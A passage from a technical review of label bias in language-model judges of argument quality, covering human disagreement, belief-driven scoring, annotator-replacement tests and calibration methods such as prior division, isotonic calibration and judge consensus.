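| Group Q, if half of the high arguments were called medium | 35% | 15% | 50% | 2.15 |

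P is better if the judge is accurate, but Q is better if the judge skews toward the middle label and calls half of the strong arguments "medium". The label counts are identical in both cases, so more labels from this judge would not show which is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges, even if each judge makes the same errors for every group. Choosing between P and Q requires outside information about the judge's errors, such as human grades for a sample of the arguments it calls "medium".

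Despite the theorem, rankings on a finer scale can still be reliable, for example when one group gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s. Vossler and colleagues ranked language models on five benchmarks and tested how much the rankings changed when a judge's error rates were allowed to differ between the models. The rankings barely changed on three benchmarks, including SummEval and MT-Bench, which use scales with several levels. They changed more on Omni-MATH, a three-level task where the models' scores were close together. They also changed on MMLU Pro, which has only right and wrong answers, so a two-grade scale gives little protection when the judge treats some groups differently.

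Ordinary error bars leave out uncertainty about the judges' errors. On Omni-MATH, 95% intervals from resampling the judges' scores contained a model's true rank only 36.8% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for unknown judge errors contained it 73.7% of the time.

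## When a skewed distribution is an error

Measuring skew against human labels means treating those labels as correct, which is harder to justify when people disagree. On the Dagstuhl corpus, agreement was low among the experts (alpha of 0.40) and among the students (0.37), and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.25 between the two groups. The students also gave more high grades than the experts, so a model could match one group's distribution of labels and look skewed against the other's.

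### How far people agree

The agreement figures within each group are probably too high. The corpus's creators chose the three experts from a pool of seven partly because they had agreed in a pilot study, and the students' figure uses only the three most similar sets of grades when an argument had more than three. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer et al., 2025) recalculates alpha with every available annotator and adds crowdworkers who had graded the same arguments.

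| Quality | Experts | Students, selected grades | Students, all grades | Crowdworkers | Experts and all students together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Effectiveness | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Reasonableness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Other datasets are no more reliable as a reference. For IBM-Rank-30k, ten crowdworkers per argument said whether they would recommend it for a speech. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) reports an average kappa of 0.12 between these workers, although the researchers had picked them for their reliability in earlier tasks. Webis-ArgQuality-20 has no agreement figure because a single crowdworker judged each pair of arguments. According to Ocampo and colleagues, quality control consisted of requiring an approval rate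 of at least 95% on the crowdsourcing platform. If a model disagrees with half of these labels, nobody can tell whether a second crowdworker would have agreed with more of them.

Label shares can still be meaningful when agreement on individual arguments is low, because two people can disagree about which arguments deserve a high grade and still give the same number of high grades. The experts and the students both used all three grades often, and neither group gave the middle grade nearly as often as Mistral-22b, which gave it 83% of the time in *ArgBench*.

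Averaging human grades can also increase the share of middle labels. Suppose three people give the same grade to 40% of arguments and pick grades at random for the rest, with all three grades equally common. Their alpha is 0.40, like the experts'. Each person answers "medium" a third of the time, but the rounded average of their grades is "medium" for 56% of the arguments. A model that predicted this average perfectly would seem skewed toward the middle label when compared with the individual grades. Averaging would not explain a share of 83%, however, because the rounded average would be "medium" only 70% of the time even if all three people graded entirely at random.

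### An error, another standard or a range of opinion

One view is that any skew relative to human labels is an error. Effectiveness, for example, is defined by how an argument affects an audience, so a model that misjudges the audience's reaction is wrong even if it is consistent. Disagreement between individuals is a weak objection, because much of it cancels out in an average. If the kappa of 0.12 in the IBM data is roughly the correlation between two workers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten workers a reliability of about 0.58. Side skew is the clearest case of error, because coming second does not make an argument better under any theory of argument.

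Another view is that the model consistently applies a stricter or more lenient standard. People draw the boundaries of grades like "low" and "high" in different places. Wachsmuth and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models contain knowledge from many contexts but lack, by default, information about what matters in a particular one. GPT-3.5's shift from medium to high grades under the novice wording fits this view. A consistently strict model is still useful for finding the best arguments, and a clearer prompt might be enough to adjust its standard.

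However, even groups of people whose label shares differ may disagree about more than how strictly to grade. When Romberg and colleagues plotted the groups' average grades for overall quality against each other, the experts' and crowdworkers' averages followed the same general trend, but the experts' and students' averages had almost no relationship. The students were more generous, and they also preferred different arguments.

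Romberg and colleagues take a third view, called perspectivism, which rejects a single correct grade. A reader's background and values affect how good an argument seems, so a majority vote can erase a valid minority opinion. On this view, a model should predict how a particular population's grades for each argument are distributed. Few datasets allow this. Of the 103 they reviewed, only 24 include individual annotators' labels, and they considered 14 of those relevant to this approach.

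They also simulated a model that had learned one group's average grades perfectly and scored it against another group's grades. Its error could still be large. On the three-grade scale, the average error for overall quality was 0.69 points between experts and students and 0.43 between experts and crowdworkers.

A second part of the simulation, which compares the full distributions of grades, is less reliable. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that labels must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. This distance cannot be smaller than the gap between the two averages. But the published distance between experts and students is 0.16 and the gap between their averages is 0.69, so the two figures cannot both be correct on the same scale.

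Perspectivists also have to separate differences of opinion from mistakes. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of the disagreement comes from annotation errors. They point out that the Dagstuhl experts disagreed even though they had developed the taxonomy themselves, which makes simple misunderstanding a less likely cause.

A judge that labels every argument "medium" is in error under each of these views. Its labels don't match people's grades, follow a standard, or reproduce the range of opinion on any argument that people disagree about.

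### Telling a standard from insensitivity

To distinguish a judge that responds to quality but has an unusual standard from one that doesn't respond to quality, researchers need to see how the labels change as the arguments get better or worse. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses suitable measures for yes-or-no judgments. A model reads a post and a reply, either in the role of the poster or as an outside observer, and judges whether the reply would change the poster's view. Besides kappa, the paper reports the true positive rate (the share of effective replies that the model accepts) and the false positive rate (the share of ineffective replies that it accepts).

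The following invented judges each assess 50 effective and 50 ineffective replies:

| Judge | Effective replies accepted | Ineffective replies accepted | All accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 48 | 32 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Insensitive | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Inaccurate but not skewed | 33 | 17 | 50 | 0.32 |

The lenient judge can't be distinguished from the insensitive one by label distribution, or from the inaccurate one by kappa, but the two acceptance rates distinguish all three. If the lenient judge also reports probabilities, raising its threshold for "yes" should remove many of its false positives while losing few true positives, but no threshold would help the insensitive judge.

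For a scale rating, a researcher could weaken a strong argument step by step, first by removing a premise and then by replacing the rest with irrelevant remarks. A judge that applies "medium" broadly should eventually answer "low". If it never does, a different standard no longer plausibly explains the skew. The same test works in the other direction for a judge that gives too many high grades.

### Stricter scores for debate speeches

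*Debatable Intelligence* provides the best evidence that models can apply a different standard. Larger models gave debate speeches lower scores than people did but often ranked them similarly. The study took pairs of human raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater with a model and recalculated weighted kappa. By this measure, some models, including Qwen-72B, agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. The study also calculated the rank correlation between each model's scores and the average of the 15 human ratings per speech.

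Kappa and rank correlation sometimes put the judges in a different order. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a higher kappa than the 70-billion-parameter version but a lower rank correlation. The study attributes this to the smaller model's label distribution, which was closer to the human one.

Qwen-72B marked down synthetic speeches, such as those written by GPT-2, but not speeches by humans, so "stricter" does not quite describe the larger models. It exaggerated the difference between good and bad speeches, but its scores could still follow a consistent standard. Across the sources of speeches, five strong judges' average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.85 to 0.92, though the judges did not fully reproduce the human ranking of the sources.

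The study suggests that models may be more decisive than people, and that averaging many human ratings smooths out extremes. Averaging can explain why human scores for individual speeches are less extreme. But it can't explain the gap between average human and model scores for the GPT-2 speeches, because averaging the ratings of each speech does not change the average for the whole group.

### Scores that depend on the claim

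A consistent standard should not change with the side an argument takes. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims (473 subjective, 442 misinformation and 348 harmful). The arguments include matched ones for opposing positions, some of them unsupported assertions. Fifteen models rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

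In one example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 received a 1, and its negation received a 6. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither contains any evidence. Every model scored the negated versions of harmful claims higher than the originals. With the first of four prompts, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B, and was 2.51 for DeepSeek V3.2.

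None of the four prompts solved the problem for harmful claims or misinformation, including one that instructed the models to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement. Explicit instructions of this kind made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. Zahraei and colleagues read the explanations that eight models gave for scoring bare assertions at 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the model wrote that the evidence was missing but still gave the high score, so a failure to understand the argument does not explain the score.

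The researchers then tested seven models on essays and debates, using 100 harmful stereotypes and 100 pieces of misinformation. The essays were equally well written and differed in their conclusions, while the opposing debate speeches had the same structure. The table shows the results for the harmful claims, in points:

| Judge | Advantage of the negated bare assertion | Effect of the conclusion on a good essay | Advantage of the true side in a debate |
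|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +1.86 | −3.40 | +2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.57 | −2.76 | +2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +1.83 | −0.76 | +0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.68 | −0.24 | +0.62 |

The gaps are similar for bare assertions but not for essays and debates, so a test on one kind of text doesn't predict the size of the bias on another. The prompt also affects the gap. When the researchers asked OLMo-3-7B to explain its reasoning, its debate gap grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

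An overall label distribution can hide a judge's bias toward claims it agrees with. Suppose a set of 100 arguments has 50 for such a claim and 50 against it, and people grade half of the arguments on each side "high" and half "low". A judge that labels every argument for the claim "high" and every argument against it "low" will match the human totals exactly while getting half of the arguments wrong. The totals for the Dagstuhl corpus, which balances the two sides of each topic, could hide such a bias. Comparing the judge's label shares with the human ones separately for each side would reveal it.

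One objection is that false claims do make worse arguments. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him. The score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These examples are extreme, and the average change was about 1 to 1.7 points. The training was also unusually intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones.

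The experiment shows that a belief can cause the shift, since there are no facts about Anvik for the model to track. It doesn't show that using beliefs is always wrong, because cogency requires believable premises, and a judge of cogency should mark down the claim about bleach. The results are evidence of error because the task was to judge persuasiveness, and one of the prompts explicitly excluded agreement as a criterion.

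### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues ask whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does. Their test doesn't need a correct label for each item. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, so Webis-ArgQuality-20, with one annotator per pair, does not qualify. The procedure is:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the absent annotator's label. For categories, the match is the share of remaining annotators who chose that label. For numerical scores, it is the root-mean-square error, with a smaller error counting as a better match.
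3. Give the model a point if its match is at least as good as the absent annotator's, and give the annotator a point if the reverse is true. Both get a point for a draw.
4. Average the points over all items. Call the model's average ρₘ and the annotator's ρₕ.
5. Use a paired *t*-test to check whether ρₘ > ρₕ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
6. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

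Suppose three people grade an argument "low", "medium" and "medium", and the model answers "medium". If the person who said "low" is left out, the model matches both of the remaining people and the person left out matches neither, so only the model gets a point. If one of the people who said "medium" is left out, that person and the model each match one of the remaining two, so both get a point.

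Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, with smaller values when agreement is low. None of their ten datasets concerns argument quality.

The paper acknowledges that the test can miss label skew. In its data on news summaries, the experts' majority score for consistency was 5 in 89% of cases, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral-7B passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, but it failed on the other three qualities. Its correlation with the experts over all four qualities was only 0.12. The proposed remedy gives more weight to items whose majority label is rare, so that each label counts equally.

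That remedy does not help when the human grades are already balanced, as they nearly are in the Dagstuhl corpus. The table shows ρₕ − ρₘ for a judge that always answers "medium" and three annotators who, as in the earlier example, share a judgment on some arguments and grade the rest at random. It covers three levels of agreement that the Dagstuhl experts reached. With enough arguments, the judge passes if the difference is below ε.

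| Alpha among annotators | Gap when only exact matches count | Gap when distance counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (overall quality) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 (clarity) | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| 0.17 (appropriateness) | 0.11 | −0.19 |

With an ε of 0.2, the constant judge, which always answers "Medium", fails only when agreement is highest and only exact matches count. If the scoring considers how far apart the grades are, the judge passes at all three levels of agreement, and at the lower two it would pass even with an ε of 0. This is because "Medium" is never more than one grade off, whereas an annotator who guesses can be two grades off. In these cases, a small sample may make the judge fail by chance, so collecting more data makes a useless judge more likely to pass.

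The test also fits poorly with perspectivism. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge gives the majority label when scored on exact matches and the average when scored on distance. Either choice discards minority opinions. For subjective tasks, they suggest changing the scoring to give those opinions more weight.

Calculating recall for each grade would reveal a judge that gives every argument the same grade. The Dagstuhl corpus allows this for overall quality, because its three experts agreed on the grade for 134 arguments.

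## Ways to correct label bias

Researchers can correct label bias by changing a judge's label probabilities, how a score is calculated from those probabilities, the prompt, or the finished scores. Most tests of these corrections used tweets, summaries or chatbot answers. There seem to be no published tests of the probability corrections on argument grades.

### Dividing by the label prior

Removing the prior term from the log-odds formula given earlier should leave only the evidence from the text. In practice, this means dividing each label's probability by its estimated prior and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

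| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated prior | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Judge's probabilities for one argument | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| After division | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.27 |
| After rescaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The answer changes from "medium" to "high" because the probability of "medium" for this argument is lower than its prior probability. However, the result is sensitive to errors in the estimated prior, since dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. If the estimated prior were 0.09 for "low" and 0.61 for "medium", the answer would be "low".

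Contextual calibration, the method proposed in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimates the prior with the empty-input test described earlier. It assumes that a placeholder such as "N/A" favours no label. Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" itself pushed GPT-J towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. Their own method, domain-context calibration, works as follows:

1. Collect the words from the unlabelled texts.
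2. Draw random words until the string is as long as an average text.
3. Record the judge's label probabilities for that string.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.
5. Divide the probabilities for each real item by these averages.

It raised the average macro-F1 score by 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets and by 18% for GPT-3 on a subset of them. The table shows average scores for three sets of tweets whose vocabulary strongly biased the models:

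| Model | Examples in prompt | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, with task instructions | 8 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Neither method suits argument grades well, because empty or random text deserves a low grade. Suppose a judge gives random words probabilities of 0.90 for "low", 0.07 for "medium" and 0.03 for "high", and gives a weak argument 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Dividing the argument's probabilities by those for random words gives 0.78, 2.86 and 3.33, so the corrected grade would be "high".

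Reif and Schwartz avoid artificial inputs by using the solved examples already in the prompt. They remove one example so the model can't copy its answer, ask the model to label it with the other examples in the prompt, and repeat for each example. They then average the probabilities among examples with the same correct label, average those results across the labels, and divide by the final average as before.

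In a survey of 279 tasks, contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it made label bias worse in instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped most when the prompt had few or no examples, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. With 8 or 16 examples, calibrating with the prompt's own examples worked much better than either method, although considerable bias remained on some tasks.

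This method needs more than one example per grade, because removing the only "high" example leaves none with that label. Reif and Schwartz found that uneven labels among eight examples did little harm except in extreme cases like this. The method also assumes that an unbiased judge would use all labels equally on a balanced set. Like BiasScore, it can therefore count ordinary errors on an ordered scale as a preference for "medium".

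Asato and colleagues estimate the prior from requests for random numbers, as described earlier. They add λ*B*(*y*) to the model's raw score for each number, where *B*(*y*) is the bias term and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, this is the same as dividing by the prior. They chose λ on a development set and tested five open-weight models. The table shows average rank correlations with human scores:

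| Task | No correction | Contextual | Random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

Contextual calibration did better than Asato and colleagues' method on two of the four tasks, although they conclude that their method outperforms earlier ones. Their method's lead on sentence similarity comes almost entirely from Llama-3.1-8B. Without that model, the averages are 0.776 for random numbers after task instructions and 0.773 for contextual calibration.

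The correction can miss a skew, as it did in the helpfulness task. On a scale from 0 to 4, four of the five judges gave most answers a 3. When asked for random numbers, the models did not favour 3, so the correction raised the probability of that score. The strength of the correction, λ, is also hard to set. When the researchers raised the upper limit on λ from 1 to 10, the average correlation for summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the development set did not carry over to the test set.

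### Equal shares and human shares

Forcing a judge to use every label equally often is a mistake when the arguments are not evenly spread across the labels. Suppose 70 of 100 arguments deserve "medium", 15 "low" and 15 "high". A perfect judge forced to give each label to a third of them could get at most about 63 right, because it would have to label more than half of the medium arguments "low" or "high".

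If the true share of each label is known, the correction can multiply each probability by the ratio of that share to the prior. Suppose that in the worked example half of all arguments are medium, a quarter are low and a quarter are high. The corrected probabilities for low, medium and high become 0.29, 0.40 and 0.31, so the answer is "medium" after all.

A judge can use each label as often as people do and still get individual judgments wrong, as in the earlier confusion matrix. If it picked labels at random in the same proportions as people, it would agree with them on only 39% of the comparisons of logical quality in Webis-ArgQuality-20.

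Asato and colleagues also tested a correction of this kind, called distribution calibration, which reweights a judge's probabilities towards the distribution of human scores. On all four tasks, it brought the judges' probabilities closer to the human scores on average, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but slightly lowered the average rank correlation. For summaries, the average correlation fell from 0.344 to 0.322.

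### Scoring with the whole distribution

A researcher can also use the probability-weighted mean of the grades instead of the most likely label. A correction can raise one and lower the other. In the worked example, dividing by the prior changes the label from "medium" to "high", but it lowers the weighted mean from 2.26 to 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 3, because "low" gains more probability than "high".

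Wang and colleagues compared the two in 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set, and the weighted mean was more accurate in 92 of them. When Llama-3.1-8B scored chatbot responses one at a time without an explanation, the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%. Most of the gain came from the tied pairs described earlier.

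*TrustJudge* (2025) sets out this advantage formally. But the mean loses information too. An argument that is certainly "medium" and one that is equally likely to be "low" or "high" both get a 2. The mean also doesn't remove the label prior, so a judge biased towards the middle label will still give scores that are too close together.

Liu and colleagues combine the full probability distributions of six small judges before calculating a mean. A small network, trained on human scores, sets each judge's weight for each item. Across ten test conditions, the average rank correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and the method's advantage over that could be due to chance. Because the method multiplies probabilities, one judge that gives the right label almost no probability can rule it out for the whole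 group.

Five scales were tested, from 1–3 to 1–100. Each worked best for some combination of judge and dataset, so no scale length is a general remedy for label bias.

Correcting the probabilities has less effect once a model has written out its reasoning, because its final answer may leave little uncertainty. If the model gives "medium" a probability of 0.998 and each of the other labels 0.001, dividing by the prior from the worked example still leaves "medium" far ahead, and the weighted mean stays close to 2. Averaging the answers from several separate lines of reasoning could recover some of the uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

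### When an interface hides the probabilities

When a commercial interface returns only text, a researcher can ask the same question many times at temperature 1 and average the answers. This works poorly for models that give nearly the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did when told to answer A 70% of the time.

An alternative to using token probabilities is to ask the model to state its probabilities in words. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge compared 490 pairs of responses. When the token probability that response A would win was above 80%, it averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time. When the stated probability was above 80%, it averaged 88% and A won 76% of the time. Across five probability ranges, the average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Stated probabilities were still sometimes too high, as A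 won only 46% of the time when they averaged 69%.

More recent judges can do better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a judge gives and how often the outcome occurs. The error for stated probabilities was 0.056 for Claude Haiku, 0.075 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.087 for Claude Opus. Jev 1.14, a specialised decision model, had the lowest error, at 0.019. When the general-purpose judges, from Haiku to Opus with extended thinking, graded helpfulness on a scale, their rank correlations with human ratings were all 0.43 or 0.44.

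One possible correction is to ask the model for a probability before any verdict. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) reports that this cut a poorly calibrated model's Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) from 0.469 to 0.149, but worsened the rankings of a model that was already well calibrated.

When a model rates arguments on a scale, the researcher could ask it for a probability for each grade, adding up to 100%, and calculate the mean grade. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking for a full distribution reduced calibration error on several datasets but increased it on a set of hard mathematics problems. The same review notes that the confidence models state is mostly between 80% and 100% and tends to be a multiple of 5, so a model's preference for certain numbers can also affect the probabilities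 it gives.

### Both orders and a rule for ties

In pairwise comparison, the simplest correction for side skew is to show each pair in both orders and combine the results. If the judge's preference for a side adds a fixed amount to its log-odds, that amount helps argument X in one order and hurts it equally in the other:

> log-odds for X when shown first = quality difference + side preference
>
> log-odds for X when shown second = quality difference − side preference

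The quality difference is the average of the log-odds from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives argument X a 0.90 probability of being better when X comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, which average 0.90, or a probability of 0.71 for X. If a researcher instead converts each probability to a verdict before combining them, each argument gets one vote and the result is a tie.

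Wang and colleagues found a large difference between these two procedures, although they averaged probabilities rather than log-odds. Llama-3.1-8B could choose either response or a tie. On one benchmark, combining its two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, and averaging the probabilities before choosing an answer gave 73.1%. But naming a winner on uncertain pairs increased the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds more error than a tie. Keeping the averaged probabilities instead of choosing an answer lowered the error to 0.222.

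Judging both orders doubles the number of model calls and does not reduce tie skew. Removing the tie option is one way to address the skew. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with two options (74.2%) than with three (73.2%), but every pair in that benchmark had a known winner. On Webis-ArgQuality-20, a judge without a tie option would be wrong on every pair that people called a tie.

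If the judge can still choose a tie, the prompt should define a tie, for example as two arguments that give equally good reasons for their conclusions. Researchers should also count the ties the judge chooses separately from those created by conflicting verdicts across orders or by split votes.

The ranking method also needs a rule for ties. In the earlier example of a judge that favours ties, counting each tie as a win for both sides made three arguments with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 look almost equal. Discarding the ties recovers the original strengths, but only because the ties occurred at random. If a judge mostly calls ties on close pairs, discarding them makes the estimated gaps between arguments too large.

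Ocampo and colleagues cite a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Rao and Kupper, which keeps the ties as ties. It adds a threshold θ, which is greater than 1 and rises with the number of ties:

> probability that *i* beats *j* = γᵢ/(γᵢ + θγⱼ)

In the same example, this gives strengths of about 2.2, 1.5 and 1. The gaps are still too small, because the model treats every tie as a sign that two arguments are close.

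### Changing a rating prompt

Describing every grade gives the judge a clearer standard. On the persuasive essays discussed earlier, a full rubric brought all five judges closer to the human average. But GPT-5 avoided the extreme scores on the clock drawings even when it had a description of all six.

Zhang and colleagues tested two changes to that prompt. Adding scored drawings reduced GPT-5's average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points, close to the trained vision model's error. Removing the medical language increased it to 0.82 points, probably because those terms had helped GPT-5 understand the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also still avoided extreme scores when given examples. The researchers recommend correcting the scores afterwards but did not test that.

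Li and colleagues recommend changing the usual format of a rating prompt, for instance by listing the best grade first or replacing numbers with letters. Their evidence is weak. Listing the best grade first raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584 on one benchmark, but a random order, which they advise against, raised it to 0.595. Roman numerals tended to help GPT-4o but made three of the other four judges less accurate in most cases.

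The better-supported advice is to include a reference answer that deserves full marks. This brought accuracy to or near its highest level on both benchmarks with human scores. Arguments are harder to match with a reference, because two strong arguments may give entirely different reasons, and a judge might mark down a good argument for making a different point.

### Fitting scores to human ratings

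A researcher can use a sample of human ratings to learn how a judge's scores relate to people's, then convert the judge's other scores to match. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a straight-line conversion with a more flexible neural one. With 100 human ratings, the straight line reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as the neural conversion. But a straight line can't fit a curved bias, such as one that compresses only the ends of the scale, however many ratings are available.

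Converting scores also magnifies their random errors. If a judge's scores are half as far from 3 as they should be, doubling their distance from 3 restores the scale but also doubles the errors. A conversion also can't separate items that have the same score. Changing all of GPT-5's 4s on the clock drawings to 5s would correct the scores of many of the best drawings, but it would also raise the score of every drawing that deserved its 4.

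*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in various occupations. These people rated AI responses to work tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant acceptable without edits. They found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 97.9% (Llama-3.3-70B).

They then used isotonic calibration, which replaces each judge score with a predicted human rating and requires only that higher scores never lead to lower predictions. To keep the test fair, they fitted the conversion on some tasks and applied it to others. For the 32 set-ups with nearly complete scores, the calibration reduced the average bias to at most 0.003 points.

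The converted scores still predicted individual ratings poorly, explaining at most 8.5% of their variance. The typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for giving every response the same rating. Some of this error comes from disagreement among people, because only one person rated each response. The study therefore can't show how well the judges would have predicted an average of several ratings.

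A conversion that corrects the average can also give the wrong pass rate. If 100 responses each have a 60% chance of a human rating of 7 or more but an expected rating of 6.8, people would accept about 60 of them, while applying a cut-off of 7 to the expected rating would reject them all. In the study, applying the cut-off to the converted scores left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of acceptable responses. Predicting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less, but so did ignoring the judge and using the acceptance rate in the human sample. The human sample may therefore be enough for estimating only the overall share.

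Fine-tuning uses human labels to change the model itself. Reif and Schwartz trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 16 labelled examples per task. This improved accuracy far more than contextual or domain-context calibration did, and it made accuracy more even across labels. But BiasScore, their other measure of bias, rose, which means the average probabilities became more lopsided.

Training on more data does not guarantee a balanced judge. In Lyu and Thompson's study, two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B rated about 90% of responses acceptable when scoring them one at a time. When one of them scored several responses together, with scored examples in the prompt, its average bias changed from +1.21 to −0.65 points. A conversion fitted with the first prompt would have made the second prompt's scores worse, so researchers need to refit the conversion whenever the prompt changes.

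Models can also be trained to predict a range of opinion, which is the perspectivist aim. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains them to predict the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second of two responses. If people are evenly divided over a pair, the model should predict 50%, even if a majority of the sample chose one response.

### Consensus among judges

Without human labels, researchers can adjust each judge towards the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten language models compare answers written by the same ten models. They converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a rating by more when it was unexpected:

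> new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

*K* is normally fixed, but here a small network chose it for each comparison and could replace a clear win with a partial one. The network's inputs included how similar the two answers were to each other and to the judge's own answer, which could reveal a judge's preference for its own style. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

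On 100 new questions with human preferences, the network reduced the standard deviation between judges from 194 to 71 rating points and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. However, averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so the corrected judges still agreed less with human ratings, on average, than the consensus the network learned from.

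Agreement among judges is not enough to show that a correction has worked. Removing the information about each judge's own answer reduced the standard deviation even further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.510, which made the ratings worse than the judges' original ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. Suppose nine judges overrate a model by 50 points and the tenth is accurate. Their average rating is 45 points too high. If all ten adopt that average, the total error is still 450 points, and the judge that was accurate now overrates the model by 45 points.

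Models may well share a label bias, and combining their judgements would not remove it. In Lyu and Thompson's study, 29 of the 33 set-ups gave lower average scores than people did, and combining judges left a median bias of −1.31 points on the nine-point scale. Averaging would cancel a preference for the first or second argument only if some judges favoured the first about as strongly as others favoured the second. All four models that compared persuasive Reddit messages favoured the second, so their consensus would have too.
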